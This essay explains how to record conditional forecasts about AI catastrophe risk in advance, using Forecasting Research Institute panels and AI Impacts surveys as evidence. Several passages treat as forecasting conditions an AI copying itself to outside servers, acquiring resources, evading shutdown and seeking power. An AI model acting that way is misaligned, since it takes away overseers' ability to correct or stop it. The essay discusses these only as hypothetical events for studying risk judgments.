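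Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median researcher's probability that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome stayed at 5%. The wording of the question made a bigger difference to the date. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when all human occupations would be fully automatable, the combined answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for all tasks. The surveys also reached different samples of researchers, so part of any change may come from who replied.

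## Panels asked in advance how new evidence would move them

Advance updating works only if people can say what they would believe after seeing particular evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, has asked several panels to do this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds.

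Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. For eight weeks they all read, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

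Doom here meant only AI causing either human extinction by 2100 or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's p(doom) went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their figures and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. So the arguments probably changed forecasts even less than the medians suggest. Both sides could summarise each other's case well, which makes it unlikely that misunderstanding explains the small change.

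### The events they chose

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 candidate events and turned 33 of them into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each. Participants estimated the chance of each event and their p(doom) if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the p(doom) if it didn't happen, by assuming each person's overall p(doom) was the weighted average of the two.

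This calculation can expose a gross inconsistency, because sometimes no figure for the other case would give the right average. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 answers, 2% of the total, as incoherent. But milder inconsistencies would have gone unnoticed, because the calculation would still have given a possible figure.

These are the median answers for some of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance | Worried group: p(doom) if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: p(doom) if it happens |
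|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their p(doom) | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
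| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Both groups said they would learn a lot if people who currently agreed with them changed their minds. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction at about 0.4%. If we treat that median as one coherent person's credence, the 1/x limit allows at most an 8% chance that it will reach 5%. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance, which is within the limit. The worried group gave it 30%, which is above the limit, but they weren't being incoherent, because they thought the superforecasters were wrong, and people can expect others' credences to shift even when they can't expect it of their own.

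The arrival of very capable AI would barely change the sceptics' p(doom). The median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Learning that this would happen could therefore raise their p(doom) by at most a ninth, from 0.10% to 0.11%. They doubted that AI would want to kill everyone, or could do it by 2100. Their estimate could still change more if such AI arrived unexpectedly early.

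### Why the gap was expected to stay open

The finding about copying and evading shutdown was the best candidate for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| p(doom) if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% |
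| p(doom) if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If evaluators report such a finding, the gap between the two will widen to about 30 points. If they don't, it will narrow to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues used a 22% chance of such a report, which lies between the two forecasts, and calculated that learning the outcome would close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one point.

Conservation of expected evidence helps explain why the figure is so low. Yael's later credences must average 22.9% by Yael's own probabilities, and Blake's will barely move either way, so Yael should expect the gap to stay the same. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, and so should expect Yael's credence to fall to about 21%. All of the expected convergence comes from their disagreement over how likely the finding is.

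Events after 2030 may settle more of the disagreement. When the institute asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups could be right about everything that happens by 2030 and still disagree about the rest of the century.

### A threshold AI had already crossed

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again for 13 cases in which AI had reached a specified capability by early 2026 (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025).

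The median expert's overall estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team until after 2030, and they expected most of the other capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had virologists take the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025.

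Suppose one person held both median estimates, and write q for the chance they gave to AI passing the test by early 2026 and y for their estimate if it didn't. Coherence requires

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × y

Since y can't be negative, q can be at most 20%. If someone put q at 5%, y would be about 0.24%, so the low overall estimate was consistent with expecting the capability late. Expecting AI to pass the test in the 2030s gave them no reason to move to 1.5%, since the question was about 2028. But once they learned about o3, their estimate should have risen fivefold.

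The institute had asked the panelists to imagine the test being passed by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. A careful answer of 1.5% had therefore already allowed for the possibility that such an early pass would show the test was easier than it looked. The panelists would need some further reason to stay at 0.3%.

The institute doesn't appear to have published a follow-up survey of these 68 people, so we don't know whether they changed their forecasts, but a later panel offers a hint. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after the o3 result. Their median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was again 0.3%, although their definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. If they knew about o3 and reasoned like the first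 panel, their median should have been nearer 1.5%. But they were different people, and some may not have heard of the result or may have thought the test unimportant.

### When the result arrived

This second panel comes closest to the comparison needed for advance updating. Its members forecast the results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One randomly chosen group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models available in summer 2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete the three core tasks. The results were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

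About three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters these results and asked again about a disaster in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also said what they would believe after a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded and 1.3% if half did. So the group's estimate after a real result of about 5% was close to its estimate for a hypothetical 5%. This is mildly encouraging, but the two figures refer to different trials. Parry and colleagues also don't report whether each person's estimate matched what that person had predicted, and group medians can match even if individuals miss in opposite directions. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial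 may not have caused all of the change.

The trial also gives the first panel a better reason for staying below 1.5%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a gap between how well models score on biology tests and how much they help novices in a laboratory. It warns against treating the results as a worst case, partly because better biology models have appeared since. Someone who raised their estimate to 1.5% after o3 passed the test could reasonably lower it part of the way after reading the paper.

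No published study appears to compare individuals' conditional forecasts about AI risk with the credences they held once the condition came true. The 2023 project offers a little evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues note that worried participants often didn't expect particular policies to change their estimates much, but a few then changed them substantially because policymakers were paying attention to AI. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Outside AI, the nearest evidence concerns feelings and choices, such as the students who agreed to tell their class a joke and backed out on the day. It gives people some reason to doubt their predictions about themselves, but it doesn't show how far off their predicted probabilities will be.

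The Forecasting Research Institute could run the missing test with a panel it already has. Its *Introducing LEAP* presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares those answers with new ones from April and May 2026.

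Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of these experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. These changes look small for nine months of fast progress, but we can't tell whether they were too small, because the panel didn't say in 2025 what it would believe after nine months like those.

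In 2023, the median participant in the worried group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. Neither group thought this would change their p(doom) much. AI has since solved such problems, including the Millennium Prize problem that Patel cites, so the participants could now check whether their p(doom) changed as little as they expected.

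### Keeping a record

Anyone can run this test on themselves. They write down an event and a deadline, the chance that it will happen, and their p(doom) if it does and if it doesn't. Suppose someone at 8% picks the event that a named evaluator will report, by the end of 2027, that an AI system copied itself to outside servers and resisted removal. They give it a 30% chance, and think they would be at 20% if it happened and 6% if it didn't. The average is

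0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 6% = 10.2%

They said 8%, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. If they still believe the other three on reflection, they should raise their estimate to 10.2% today.

If the evaluator reports such an incident, they should move to 20%, according to their recorded answers. Someone who wants to stay at 12% has to explain why their earlier answer was mistaken, which guards against moving too late. Someone who wants to go to 40% has to name something about the incident that they hadn't expected, which guards against counting it twice.

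They can also use the record to remember to become less worried if nothing happens, which is easy to forget because it doesn't make the news. If the 30% was spread evenly over two years, they should go from 10.2% to about 8.5% after a first year without an incident, and to 6% after a second.

The chance of the event deserves as much thought as the p(doom) that follows it. If forecasters should have given the incident a 60% chance, their p(doom) should be 14.4% today, even though both conditional forecasts are unchanged. Panels have often expected AI to pass tests later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in its 2022 tournament had underestimated scores on several benchmarks. In spring 2026, the expert panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80%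 of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But the forecasters of the biology trial expected too much, so a fixed correction for "faster than expected" wouldn't always help.

Listing events separately can lead to double counting again. Suppose the person above also thinks that a developer shutting down an expensive model for seeking power would move their odds as much as the first event. If both happen, treating them as independent would take the person from 10.2% to 20% and then to about 35%. But the developer may have shut the model down because of the evaluator's report, in which case the second event adds very little. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations of events, so their results can't show how to combine the updates. For events that may share a cause, a forecaster needs an entry for both happening as well as one for each alone.

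### Conditions that don't mean what they seem to

Two people can agree on the wording of an event and imagine different things. One of the 2023 sceptics pointed out that an AI might copy itself and evade shutdown in a weak form that barely met the criteria. A person who expects AI to be safe will mostly imagine cases like that, while a worried person will imagine a system that governments can't turn off. The two may give very different conditional forecasts yet react the same way to the actual incident. It helps to write separate entries for a case that barely meets the criteria and for a clear demonstration.

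The expert panel had a worse problem with its scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of that scenario. But the experts had been estimating what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone could answer 23% while being sure that rapid progress wouldn't happen, if they expected 23% of panellists to say it had. The institute corrected its account after readers pointed this out.

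The mistake matters to anyone averaging conditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10% chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if progress by 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. Suppose for simplicity that the 2% applies whenever progress isn't rapid. Treating 23% as the probability of rapid progress then gives an overall risk of about 3.8%. If the person actually gives rapid progress a 5% chance, the overall risk is 2.4%.

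A clear condition doesn't help much if the forecast attached to it was a guess. In 2023 the worried group estimated what their p(doom) would be after two separate incidents in which AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people. Their median answer was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a slightly different version, below the 25% they had started with. One participant said 90% and another said 6%. Someone who later followed the ten-minute answer might have changed their estimate in the wrong direction.

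People should revisit their conditional forecasts while the event is still hypothetical, and note the date and reason for any change. If they wait until it happens, they will struggle to tell whether a new forecast comes from more careful thought or from fear.
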